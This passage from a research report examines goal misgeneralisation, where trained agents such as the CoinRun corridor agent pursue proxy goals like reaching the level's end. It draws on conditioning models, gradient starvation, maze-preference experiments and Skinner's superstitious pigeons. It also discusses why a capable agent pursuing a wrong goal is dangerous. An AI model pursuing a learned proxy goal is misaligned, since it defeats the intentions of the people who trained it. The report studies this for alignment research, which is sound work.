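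A developer would briefly tune the corridor agent on a few levels with the coin on a ledge, and train a fresh network on the same levels. If the old agent starts collecting coins much sooner, it already had most of the skill. The developer would also check that the agent reliably reached the right-hand end of new levels before tuning. The agent-versus-device comparison has no tuning step, so the two definitions can give different results. In each case below, the agent misses the coin and earns little reward.

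| What the agent does | Agent-versus-device definition | Capability definition |
|---|---|---|
| Takes varied detours to the right-hand end; soon learns to fetch the coin | Goal misgeneralisation | Goal misgeneralisation |
| Takes varied detours to the right-hand end; needs long training to reach the ledge | Goal misgeneralisation | Capability failure |
| Pushes against every barrier; soon learns to fetch the coin | Device, so no goal to misgeneralise | Depends on whether "keep pressing right" counts as a goal |

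*Goal Misgeneralization* presents the capability condition as an improvement because it picks out the cases of concern more precisely. The condition also helps developers choose what training to add, since an agent that cannot climb needs practice at climbing, while one that can climb but runs past the coin needs levels that place the coin away from the wall. But the definition sets no limit on how much tuning counts as "a little", and its proponents call their account of capability provisional.

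The agent that pushes against barriers raises a different difficulty, which is that almost any behaviour achieves something. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores how much better than chance we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given goal. In its example, a mouse chooses between two directions, one of which leads to cheese. The mouse scores 0.19 if it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time and 0.69, the maximum, if it always does. But a system that always does the same thing in the same situation also gets the maximum score for the "goal" of performing exactly those actions. The paper avoids this by scoring only goals that concern outcomes in the world, not the system's own actions. *Goal Misgeneralization* deals with it by requiring the task to be non-trivial.

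MacDermott and colleagues also found that enlarging the target area in a small grid world lowered an optimal policy's score for that target. More policies do well on an easy target, so success on it is weaker evidence of a goal. The end of an open corridor is a very easy target, and a barrier makes it harder to reach.

### The sceptical case

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (Hadshar, 2023) concluded that researchers could not currently prove that a system had learned the wrong goal, because they could observe only what it did. The published examples therefore established only "behavioral or functional" goal misgeneralisation. The review drew on interviews with six researchers who work on extreme risks from AI, and they were cautious even though none of them was sceptical about those risks. One of them, Victoria Krakovna, who had helped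 to write *Goal Misgeneralization*, said that researchers speak of a wrong goal partly as shorthand, and that the system may just be following the wrong heuristic.

Hadshar's other objection is that wrong goals and failed skills are hard to tell apart in practice. Her example is an image classifier that learned to call tumours malignant when there was a ruler in the picture. It could be described as competently pursuing the wrong goal, detecting rulers, but also as lacking skill at recognising malignant tumours. Hadshar adds that if learning a badly wrong goal usually makes a system visibly incompetent as well, developers are unlikely to deploy it.

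The capability definition offers a way to decide the tumour case. If training on a few pictures without rulers makes the classifier good at recognising malignancy, it already had the skill and was using the wrong cue. If it has to learn almost from scratch, it never had the skill. The amount of training needed may well fall somewhere in between, so Hadshar is right that the boundary is blurred, but some cases are still clearly on one side or the other.

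Hadshar's claim that researchers can observe only behaviour is too strong for the small agents, because Langosco and colleagues did look inside theirs. This did not settle what the agent's goal was, since its actor and critic had learned different proxies. Hadshar herself mentions the reply that if a capable system behaves as though it had the wrong goal, it is misaligned for practical purposes, whatever its internal representations look like.

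Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe a stronger sense of "goal". A policy plans towards an *internally represented goal* if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Their example is PlaNet, an agent that learns separate models of its current state, of how actions change that state, and of how much reward each state brings. It generates many possible action sequences, predicts where each would lead, estimates the total reward and uses these estimates to refine its plan.

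In a system built like this, wrong goals and missing skills can be in different components. If the corridor agent worked this way, not knowing that ladders lead upwards would be a fault in its model of how actions change the world, while rating the right-hand wall above the coin would be a fault in its reward model. Ngo and colleagues observe that better predictions would normally reduce capability failures, but could make goal misgeneralisation worse if the reward model is wrong, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong outcome.

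The CoinRun agent has no such separate parts for planning. Ngo and colleagues argue that a single network could still represent outcomes and plans implicitly. They cite some evidence, such as networks trained only for reward in a simple car-racing game that also learned to predict the results of their actions. But they call the extent of such planning an open question and take no firm position on existing networks, since their argument is mainly about more capable future ones. They therefore answer Hadshar in principle, by describing a fact that inspecting a network could establish, but they give no reason to think that the CoinRun agent has such a goal.

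### Does a thermostat have goals?

Philosophers and computer scientists were debating when a machine can be said to have beliefs and wants long before anyone trained an agent to play CoinRun, and they often used the thermostat as an example. The computer scientist John McCarthy defended a liberal view in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He held that ascribing a belief or a want to a machine is *legitimate* when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and *useful* when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. He gave a simple thermostat three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He admitted that nobody needs these ascriptions to understand a thermostat, and that he made them partly to provoke.

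His best argument comes from a heating repair. The upstairs of his house got too hot, and one possible cause was that a thermostat wrongly "believed" it was cold there. In fact, a controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water but "couldn't", because a valve had stuck. This wording was useful because it separated a wrong belief from a missing ability, much as one separates a wrong goal from a missing skill in a game agent. A heating engineer could have said the same thing in terms of sensors and valves.

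In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the *design stance*, we assume that it will work as designed, as we do with an alarm clock. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett argues that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in abundance really is a believer. He applies this stance to people, clams, chess computers, thermostats and lightning, which an electrician described to him as wanting to find the best way to ground.

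Dennett holds that belief is an objective phenomenon, although one can discern it only by using the predictive strategy. This is his reply to the objection that, if even lightning can be said to want things, talk of wants is only a convenient description and tells us nothing about the thing described. In a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he describes the patterns that the strategy picks out as "absorbing physical perturbations". A barrier in a corridor is such a perturbation. If the prediction "it will end up at the right-hand wall" stays true however the tester rearranges the barriers, it captures a pattern that a list of button presses would miss.

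Orseau and colleagues are less committed to an objective answer. They hold that an observer can describe any physical system as either an agent or a device, and that the probability of each description depends on the observer's background knowledge. They put the thermostat on a "knife edge" between the two, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions.

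Bennett, who otherwise sides with Dennett, thinks the thermostat is just a device. A simple thermostat has one kind of input and one kind of output, so a mechanical rule covers everything it does and it fails the unity condition. A controller that also opened vents, lowered blinds and started the boiler earlier on cold mornings, all to bring the house to 18 degrees, would come closer to having a goal. This position seems the most useful for judging learning machines, because it turns a dispute about words into a question that experiments can address. Bennett accepts that the condition is a matter of degree, and it applies to both animals and machines.

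### How strong a preference does each claim need?

Many practical claims about a learner require only that its choices be stable. We can predict that a maze agent will go for the yellow gem again, or that a thermostat will keep the house at the temperature a guest preferred, if the learner chose consistently when it was capable of the alternative. The thermostat's owner has the same reason to correct it whether or not it has a goal by Bennett's standard. Likewise, findings that maze agents choose coherently among unfamiliar objects do not depend on what the agents represent internally.

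A claim that the learner will overcome obstacles to reach its proxy needs evidence that it takes detours when the direct path is blocked, because a barrier is enough to stop an agent that only presses "right". The argument that a skilful agent with the wrong goal is more dangerous than an incompetent one needs the same evidence, at least where the danger comes from the agent's ability to get around obstacles.

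Some claims about how a learner works, or what it will do with new abilities, require it to have an internal representation that functions as a goal. Two examples are the claim that better predictions will make an agent's behaviour worse and the claim that a developer could find its goal inside the network and replace it. An agent's behaviour in a maze can make such a representation more plausible, but a sufficiently elaborate set of reactive rules could produce the same behaviour.

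## Why does a learner settle on one proxy and not another?

If the coin in CoinRun is always at the end of the level during training, a reward for touching the coin is identical to a reward for reaching the end. Two networks trained from the same random seed, one on each reward, would finish with identical weights, however long the training lasted. If the coin is then placed elsewhere, whether a learner prefers the coin or the end of the level must therefore depend on something other than the reward, such as which features it picks up most readily, what it learned earlier, or chance.

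A similar gap appears in *inverse reinforcement learning*, where a program observes behaviour and tries to infer the reward function behind it. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identified a key issue they called "degeneracy": many reward functions make the same observed behaviour optimal. A reward of zero for everything always qualifies, because it makes every behaviour optimal. They therefore had to add a heuristic that picks the reward function that best separates the observed policy from worse ones.

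*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) showed that the ambiguity between reward functions can remain even with infinite data. This ambiguity is harmless if all the candidates lead to the same decisions, as they often do while the environment stays the same. But suppose an action leads to state A half the time and to state B otherwise. A reward of 1 in both states averages 1, and so does a reward of 10 in A and −8 in B. A method that depends only on the average cannot tell these apart. If the environment changes so that the action leads to A nine times out of ten, the first reward function still averages 1, but the second averages 8.2.

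Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of methods that infer a reward function, the inferred reward is essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment responds differently to the same actions. They add that if the new environment has very different states, what the method infers about them depends mostly on its *inductive bias*, its built-in tendency to favour some solutions over others. The theorem does not apply directly to a game agent, which does not infer a reward function in this way. But the agent's training data also leave several candidate goals, and its own biases have to determine which one it learns.

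### Dividing one reward between two cues

The simplest model of this selection comes from animal psychology. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that a cue, such as a light, precedes something important, such as food. Sosa and Treviño (2026), in *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability*, give the change in a cue's strength after each trial as

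Δ*V*<sub>X</sub> = *α*<sub>X</sub> *β* (*λ* − Σ*V*)

Here *V*<sub>X</sub> is how strongly cue X predicts the outcome, and *α*<sub>X</sub> is the learning rate for that cue, which psychologists identify with the cue's salience. *β* is a rate that depends on the outcome, *λ* is the outcome (1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't), and Σ*V* is the combined prediction of all the cues present. The term in brackets is therefore the prediction error, which is the same for every cue present.

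Suppose the cues are the coin and the end wall in CoinRun, with rates of 0.1 and 0.4 respectively, and *β* is 1. Both cues start at zero, and each successful level gives a reward of 1.

| Level | Combined prediction | Error | Coin afterwards | Wall afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.1875 | 0.75 |
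| Limit | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The error is the same for both cues, so the wall gains four times as much weight as the coin in every level. Learning stops when the two weights add up to 1, so the coin's weight ends at 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and the wall's at 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If a test level separates the coin from the wall, a learner that heads for whatever has the higher predicted value will go to the wall.

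Without the wall, the coin's low rate would only have slowed learning. The coin would have reached a weight of 0.9 after 22 levels, compared with 5 for the wall alone, and both would eventually have approached 1. When the two compete, the difference in speed becomes a permanent difference in weight, an effect psychologists call *overshadowing*. Sosa and Treviño illustrate it with a squirrel that finds fruit under a tree with a distinctive shape and a strong seasonal smell. The squirrel learns to follow the smell, and when the smell is gone it fails to recognise the tree by its shape.

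The rates in the table are invented. The rule describes predictions, not actions, so it is a better model of the CoinRun agent's critic, which assigned a high value to the end of the level with or without a coin, than of its actor, which moved right.

Animals do not follow the rule exactly either. Sosa and Treviño cite experiments in which overshadowing appeared after a single trial, even though the rule lets cues compete only after they have gained some strength. In others, an overshadowed cue regained its effect after experimenters repeatedly presented the stronger cue with no outcome. The animals had apparently learned more about the weaker cue than their behaviour showed.

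### The effect of a head start

Now suppose the agent first trains on levels that end in a bare wall, with a point for reaching it, until the wall's weight is 1. The designer then adds a coin beside the wall. The wall already predicts the whole reward, so the error is zero and the coin's weight stays at zero however many levels follow, an effect called *blocking*. Blocking is only partial if the designer adds the coin sooner. If the wall's weight is 0.5 when the coin appears, for example, the two cues divide the remaining 0.5 in the usual ratio, and the weights end at 0.1 for the coin and 0.9 for the wall.

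Earlier training can also outweigh salience. If an agent has fully learned to value the coin in levels where it appears alone, it will learn nothing about a wall that the designer adds later, even though the learning rate for the wall is four times as high. Two agents can therefore receive the same final training and end up with opposite preferences.

*Classical Conditioning* summarises the original evidence for blocking, an experiment by the psychologist Leon Kamin. An animal first learned that a signal, such as a light, preceded an electric shock. The experimenter then presented a sound together with the light, again followed by a shock. When the sound was later presented alone, the animal did not respond to it, although a shock had followed the sound every time before.

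Researchers disagree about how reliable blocking is. Sosa and Treviño describe 15 experiments with mice and rats by Maes and colleagues, none of which reproduced it. Soto replied that the choice of cues could explain many of these failures. For example, some experiments paired cues from the same sense, and in others the blocking cue and the blocked cue differed in salience, because tones tend to be more salient than lights for rodents. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, also objected that the experiments relied on a single control procedure. Maes and colleagues accept that salience probably affects when blocking occurs. Any learner that follows the rule exactly must show blocking, so the dispute is a reason not to assume that a real learner follows the rule.

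### How quickly do rare separating cases help?

The same rule can estimate the effect of a few cases that separate the cues. Suppose the agent with weights of 0.2 for the coin and 0.8 for the wall plays one level where it reaches a coin far from any wall. It predicts 0.2 and receives 1, so the coin's weight rises by 0.1 × 0.8, to 0.28. The two weights now add up to 1.08, more than the reward of 1, so both fall over the following ordinary levels and settle at 0.264 and 0.736. Starting from the original weights, one level with a wall, no coin and no reward leads to the same final weights after enough ordinary levels.

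Each separating case closes 8% of the remaining gap between the coin's weight and 1. The coin's weight overtakes the wall's after 6 cases and reaches 0.9 after 25. If 1% of levels are separating cases, reaching these points takes about 600 and 2,500 levels. The result is consistent with the CoinRun experiments, where putting the coin in a random position in 2% of levels made goal failures much rarer.

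But rare cases also give a learner little reason to change. An agent that always ran to the wall would lose the reward in only 1% of levels, so a training method that stops slightly short of the maximum reward might leave this behaviour in place. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* formalises this point by proving that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training only approximately maximises expected reward.

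### Competition between features in neural networks

For a predictor that adds up weighted features, the Rescorla-Wagner rule is a form of *gradient descent*, the standard method for training neural networks, which repeatedly changes each weight a little to reduce the error. Deep networks are more complicated, but features compete in them too. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) analysed classification networks in *Gradient Starvation*. Once a network can classify an example confidently from one feature, the error on that example is small, so the example contributes little to further learning. The network then gets too weak a signal to learn the example's other useful features.

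To define this precisely, Pezeshki and colleagues give each feature *i* a strength *s*<sub>*i*</sub> in the training data, and write *z*<sub>*i*</sub>* for the trained network's response to it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

d*z*<sub>2</sub>* / d(*s*<sub>1</sub>²) < 0

In a simplified network with two features of unequal strength whose learning is coupled, making feature 1 stronger provably leaves the network less responsive to feature 2.

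Pezeshki and colleagues' simplest demonstration uses two classes of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, a network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Longer training did not change this, nor did a different optimisation algorithm or network architecture.

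They also trained networks to sort handwritten digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). The colour of the digit agreed with the label 90% of the time in one set of training images and 80% in another, but only 10% of the time in the test. An ordinary network scored 91.1% in training but 23.7% in the test, while one trained on grey images scored 73.0% in the test. Adding a penalty for large outputs, which prevents extreme confidence, raised the test score on coloured images to 68.4%, though the researchers used the test data to choose their settings. The network trained with the penalty had learned about shape but had also kept the proxy, since it still followed colour when the images contained nothing else.

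The ordinary network's result is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because colour predicted the training labels better than shape did. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could predict them at most 75% of the time, while colour predicted them 80 or 90% of the time. To show that ease of learning matters in its own right, an experiment has to make the easier feature less predictive than the harder one.

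*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the right answer, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it. Availability is close to what this report calls salience. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape carried information about the class. A standard image network relied more on the larger shape, even when the smaller one predicted the class better. In experiments with simpler artificial data, deeper networks had a stronger bias towards the more available feature, while linear networks had little. The two features sometimes disagreed, which gave a linear network the cases it needed to find good weights. Non-linear networks also had such cases but did not make full use of them.

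Salience can't explain why a learner chose a feature if we call the feature salient only because the learner came to rely on it. In these experiments, Hermann and colleagues avoided this circularity by choosing the size of each shape before training and then predicting which shape the network would use.

A feature can also dominate because it works in most of the training examples. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed linear networks trained on data that fall into several groups. Features associated with larger groups are learned faster, and they may keep more influence after training. In the simplest case, with groups of equal spread centred one unit from the origin in perpendicular directions, a group's weight is *π*/(*σ*² + *π*), where *π* is its share of the data and *σ*² is the variance within each group. If two groups make up 95% and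 5% of the data and the variance is 0.5, their weights are 0.66 and 0.09. If the variance is 0.001, both weights are close to 1.

Rare separating cases eventually give the intended feature its full weight in the noiseless two-cue model, but they may never do so in noisy data. The penalty used in the coloured-digit experiment restrains confidence, but Lim and colleagues found that the imbalance can also persist under that penalty, so confidence cannot be the only cause. Their proofs cover linear networks, but they observed similar patterns in more complex ones.

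### Predicting preferences from an agent's training

All these network results concern classification. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young studied agents that act, and tried to predict their preferences from the order and content of their training.

The agents moved through randomly generated mazes of 8 × 8 cells, receiving 1 point for reaching a goal object and losing 0.1 for every other step. The object had one of three colours (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, diamond, plus or ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations. They then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, one of the eight red or black objects. The first analysis used the resulting 12 one-stage and 96 two-stage agents, 108 in all. For the second analysis, they added agents whose mazes had also contained an irrelevant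 object during training, bringing the total to 298.

Each preference test placed two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. The tests used 24 objects, including green ones and two new shapes, and ran each of the 276 possible pairs 100 times. The first 108 agents had never faced a choice between objects in training, so no reward had taught them how to choose.

The agents' choices were mostly consistent. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. The larger the difference between two scores, the more likely the agent is to go to the higher-scoring object. They used scores from three quarters of the pairs to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. These predictions were 89.73% accurate, averaged over the full set of agents and excluding near-ties. This figure measures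 how consistent each agent was with itself, but does not show that anyone could have predicted the preferences from the training.

Shape usually influenced choices more than colour, but the balance depended on the particular features. The cross was the most salient feature and black the least. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

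Early preferences also persisted. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still pursued blue objects and diamonds, although neither had earned it any reward in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more than if it had appeared only in the second stage, and valued the new feature less. Brown and Young compare this second effect to gradient starvation.

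The salience of a colour or shape depended partly on its background. The walls of these mazes were black, which may be why black objects had so little influence. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found something similar in their mazes, where a green line competed with a yellow gem much more successfully than a red line did. When they replaced the textured background with plain black, the results for the two lines became much more alike. For animals, too, a feature's salience depends partly on its contrast with its surroundings, according to Sosa and Treviño.

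### The latent policy gradient method

To explain these patterns, Brown and Young replaced each agent's network of 4.8 million weights with a list *w* of ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes in the tests. The model gives an object the value

*v* = *φ* · *Sw*

where *φ* marks which colour and shape the object has, and the matrix *S* holds the salience of each feature, along with any effect that training on one feature has on another. When only one object is available, the agent reaches it with probability *e*<sup>*v*</sup>/(1 + *e*<sup>*v*</sup>).

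The model then simulates training by changing *w* in small steps that raise the probability of reaching the goal. A second term, with weight *τ*, rewards some remaining uncertainty in the choice, which stops the value at 1/*τ* when it would otherwise keep growing. Each stage starts from the final *w* of the previous one. Brown and Young call this a *latent policy gradient* because it applies the usual training step to a few hidden, or latent, variables instead of the whole network.

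When the maze contains no irrelevant object, every step moves *w* in the same direction, *S*<sup>T</sup>*φ*, so a formula gives the end point directly:

*w*<sub>new</sub> = *w*<sub>old</sub> + [(1/*τ* − *φ* · *Sw*<sub>old</sub>) / ‖*S*<sup>T</sup>*φ*‖²] *S*<sup>T</sup>*φ*

The term in round brackets is the difference between the target value and the goal object's current value. Training divides this difference among the object's features according to their salience, as in the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Geometrically, training *projects* *w* onto the flat surface containing every *w* that gives the goal object its target value, moving it there by the shortest path.

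Suppose all features are equally salient and have no effects on each other, and the target value is 4. If the agent first trains on a red cross, red and cross start at zero and gain 2 each. If it then trains on a red diamond, that object already has a value of 2 because it is red. Only 2 remains to be learned, so red and diamond gain 1 each.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
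| Red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red diamond only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The second row reproduces all three effects. Cross keeps its value of 2 although it is absent from the second stage (persistence), red rises to 3 instead of 2 (strengthening), and diamond reaches only 1 instead of 2 (inhibition). In total, a red diamond is now worth 4 and a red cross is worth 5, so the model predicts that the agent will prefer its old goal to the one it has just trained on. Nobody would notice this preference during the second stage, because the mazes contain no crosses.

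When features differ in salience, they take unequal shares of the value. In the model fitted to the real agents, the entries that act as learning rates were about 8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamond. Ignoring the effects of features on each other, training on a red cross would give cross about two thirds of the value, while training on a red diamond would give red slightly more than half. These shares agree with the preferences of the two agents described above.

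Brown and Young fitted one set of 57 numbers to all 298 agents and compared the result with simpler models. The errors below measure how far predicted choices were from observed choices, so lower is better. For the last column, they fitted each model only to one-stage agents and then tested it on two-stage agents.

| Model | All agents | Fitted to one stage, tested on two |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
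| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Ignores everything but the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Treats all outcomes as equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The full model does well, given that even a model with separate feature values fitted directly to every agent's choices had an error of 0.125. When Brown and Young counted only episodes in which the agent reached one of the two objects, the full model predicted the preferred one with 79% accuracy. Ignoring the first stage makes the predictions much worse, which supports the claim that early preferences persist.

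The evidence that order matters is weaker. Across all the agents, the model that ignores order does almost as well as the full model. Order matters more in the second test, and the agents did behave differently when Brown and Young reversed the order of two goals that share a feature. Still, knowing which goals an agent has trained on is far more useful than knowing which came first.

All the agents used the same network architecture and training algorithm, trained in the same kind of maze, and went through at most two stages. The salience values come from fitting the model to hundreds of these agents, so anyone with a different network or environment would have to measure them again. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, so it could not represent a preference for red crosses that did not extend to other red things or other crosses.

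Each agent also came from a single random seed. Brown and Young argue that having many similar training sequences partly makes up for this. That is reasonable for averages across agents, but less so for the individual agents used as illustrations. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek changed only the seed, about half their agents preferred a red line and the rest a green one. In a model with fixed salience values, agents with the same training all have the same preferences, so the model cannot explain this split. The random starting weights probably give one feature a small initial advantage, which competition then increases.

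### Do learners favour the simplest goal?

A rival explanation is that training inherently selects the simplest goal that earns the reward. The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* suggests this for several of the standard examples. "Go to the end of the level" is simpler than a goal that also mentions the coin. "Collect shields and apples" is simpler than collecting shields only while there are monsters. The tree-harvesting agent also started with the simpler behaviour, chopping trees indiscriminately, and only later took account of how many were left.

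The post's argument depends on how many of a network's parameters a goal fixes. In a network with only three parameters, each possible setting can be pictured as a point in a room. The settings that produce a goal form a flat sheet if the goal fixes one parameter, and a line if it fixes two. A search that starts at a random point and moves to a nearby solution is more likely to reach the sheet than the line. The post presents these ideas as guesses and suggests ways to test them, such as replacing random parts of a trained network to see whether complex goals break more easily.

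The post's examples give less support than they seem to for the idea that learners favour simple goals. In the coin game, the intended goal was just to get the coin, which isn't obviously more complex than going to the end of the level. The post instead compares "go to the end of the level" with "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level", which has to be more complex because it contains the first goal. Comparing policies would make the argument stronger, since moving right may require a simpler rule for choosing actions than locating a coin does. The tree-harvesting agent changed its behaviour after indiscriminate chopping had stopped earning reward, which we would expect whether or not learners favour simple goals.

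The hypothesis also needs a measure of simplicity that does not depend on which proxy the learner settles on. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that one could in principle interpret any preference among models as some kind of simplicity bias. *SimBa* (2024), a study of network design for reinforcement learning, offers an independent measure. It scores a network architecture by how simple its outputs are with random weights, before training, because earlier studies found that this correlates strongly with how simple they are afterwards. But the score compares architectures, so it does not determine whether reaching a coin is simpler than reaching a wall for a given agent.

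Simplicity seems to explain some of the experiments poorly. "Use the colour of the circle" and "use the colour of the square" are equally simple rules, yet Hermann and colleagues could change which one a network favoured by changing the sizes of the shapes. Going to red things is no more complicated than going to diamonds, but the agent trained on a red diamond favoured red. A larger or brighter feature may be simpler *for the network*, which can use it with smaller weights, but this kind of simplicity is very close to salience.

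The two explanations often make the same predictions, because networks tend to learn simple patterns first. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that this tendency can make gradient starvation useful. If new situations resemble the training data, ignoring weaker features may protect a network from learning accidental details, but ignoring them is harmful when the strongest feature is a proxy that later stops working.

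The two differ more clearly over the effects of earlier training. If training always selected the simplest goal that earned the current reward, an agent whose goal is now a red cross should have no remaining preference for blue diamonds, which would only complicate its goal. Brown and Young's agents kept such preferences, which is evidence that simplicity is not the sole explanation. Simple features may still have an advantage because they are quicker to learn. A commenter on the forum post similarly suggested that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than how simple the finished solution is.

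## Can the timing of reward create a preference by accident?

The end wall in CoinRun accompanied the reward on every training level. A learner might also come to prefer something that preceded reward only by chance. The best-known evidence for this is an experiment with pigeons, although later studies have largely undermined its original explanation.

### The pigeons

For *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), the psychologist B. F. Skinner reduced eight pigeons to 75% of their well-fed weight and put each in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into reach for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, regardless of what the bird was doing.

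Six of the eight birds developed movements so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned anticlockwise two or three times between feeds. Another thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and the sixth made brushing movements towards the floor without touching it.

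Skinner explained this by accidental reinforcement. The bird tends to repeat whatever it happened to be doing when the food arrived. This makes it more likely to be doing the same thing when food next arrives, which strengthens the habit. Short intervals should work best, because they leave less time for unrewarded repetitions to weaken the habit.

After the food stopped coming, one bird hopped from side to side more than 10,000 times before stopping. When the food resumed, so did the hopping. The food was stopped again until the hopping died out, but when it resumed this time, the bird began walking around the cage instead. This change is what we would expect if chance determined which movement the bird learned, but the evidence comes from a single bird.

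In *The "Superstition" Experiment*, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated the procedure and observed the pigeons more closely. Four pigeons received food regardless of what they did, either every 12 seconds or at varying intervals that averaged 8 seconds, while an observer recorded 16 kinds of behaviour. The behaviour fell into two classes. Soon after eating, the birds turned, flapped their wings or did other things that rarely coincided with food. Towards the end of the interval, they settled into one activity that continued until the food came, and for all four birds this eventually became pecking at the wall around the hopper.

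The way the pecking developed is the strongest evidence against Skinner's account. For the first few sessions, three of the four birds mostly kept their heads in the hopper opening. They were also doing this most often when food arrived, so accidental reinforcement should have strengthened it. Instead, pecking abruptly replaced it. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions, having not pecked before. Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that the birds had learned when food was due and responded to that time as they would to food, by pecking. Staddon and Simmelhag accepted that this did not explain every case.

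In *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, Timberlake and Lucas (1985) tested whether coincidence with food would maintain a movement. They used food to train two pigeons to peck the wall and two to turn in circles, then gave all four free food every 15 seconds. The trained movements were now very likely to coincide with food, but they faded quickly. All four birds ended up stepping, bobbing their heads and bumping their breasts along the wall by the hopper, as untrained birds did. In another experiment, four birds developed this behaviour even though it cancelled their food, but it later declined in three of them. Losing food therefore had some effect, but Timberlake and Lucas concluded that the behaviour came mainly from the pigeon's natural ways of looking for food.

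Skinner stood by his account. In a passage quoted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection*, he wrote that he had repeated the observation many times, often as a lecture demonstration. Some papers still present his account as established fact, including *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism* (Kansala, Cicek and colleagues, 2026). But *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* (Ingvarsson and Fernandez, 2022), a review of laboratory and clinical research, found little evidence of accidental reinforcement, and the effects it did find seemed rare and brief. In one study it discusses, 20 students could operate three levers while rewards came regardless of what they did, and only three students developed consistent superstitious habits.

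The pigeon studies are therefore poor evidence that chance timing creates lasting preferences in animals. They don't settle the question for machines, because a pigeon enters the cage with its own ways of finding food, while a learning program may start with no such habits. We also know the program's update rule, so we can calculate how a coincidental reward changes the program.

### How credit reaches the wrong action

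Working out which earlier action earned a reward is called credit assignment. A common approach is to keep an *eligibility trace* for each recent action, a record that fades with time. When a reward arrives, the learner reinforces each action in proportion to what remains of its trace.

Suppose that pressing a lever delivers a coin three steps later, and that traces shrink to 0.8 of their value at each step. An agent presses the lever, waits, happens to turn left, and gets the coin one step after the turn. The trace of the press has fallen to 0.8³ = 0.51, while the trace of the turn is still 0.8, so the irrelevant turn gets more credit than the press that produced the coin. Faster fading would make this error worse, and slower fading would spread more credit to whatever the agent did before the press.

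Repetition normally corrects the error. A press precedes every coin, but if a left turn comes just before only one coin in five, it earns an average credit of 0.16 per coin, compared with 0.51 for the press. This correction can fail if the early credit makes the agent turn left more often, because turns then precede more of the later coins. Skinner proposed the same loop for pigeons.

Credit can also go to the wrong player. *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020) describes agents for a team sports game in which teammates share every reward and are penalised whenever their opponents earn one. An agent can therefore be rewarded for something it had no part in, which the developers considered a source of "superstition". They increased the batch size, the amount of experience used for each update, so that coincidences would tend to cancel out. *Superstition in the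 Network* (2019) reports apparent superstitions in agents trained on deliberately deceptive games and compares them to Skinner's pigeons, but the later pigeon studies give reason to be cautious about the comparison.

### Two actions that always earn the same reward

An accidental preference can form even when credit assignment is perfect. Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between actions A and B, and each always earns a reward of 1 immediately. The learner keeps a score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function, which for two actions gives

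*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>)

where *p* is the probability of choosing A and *z* is A's score minus B's. A *policy gradient* method then changes the scores to make rewarded choices more likely. With a step size of 1, each choice of A raises *z* by 2(1 − *p*), and each choice of B lowers it by 2*p*.

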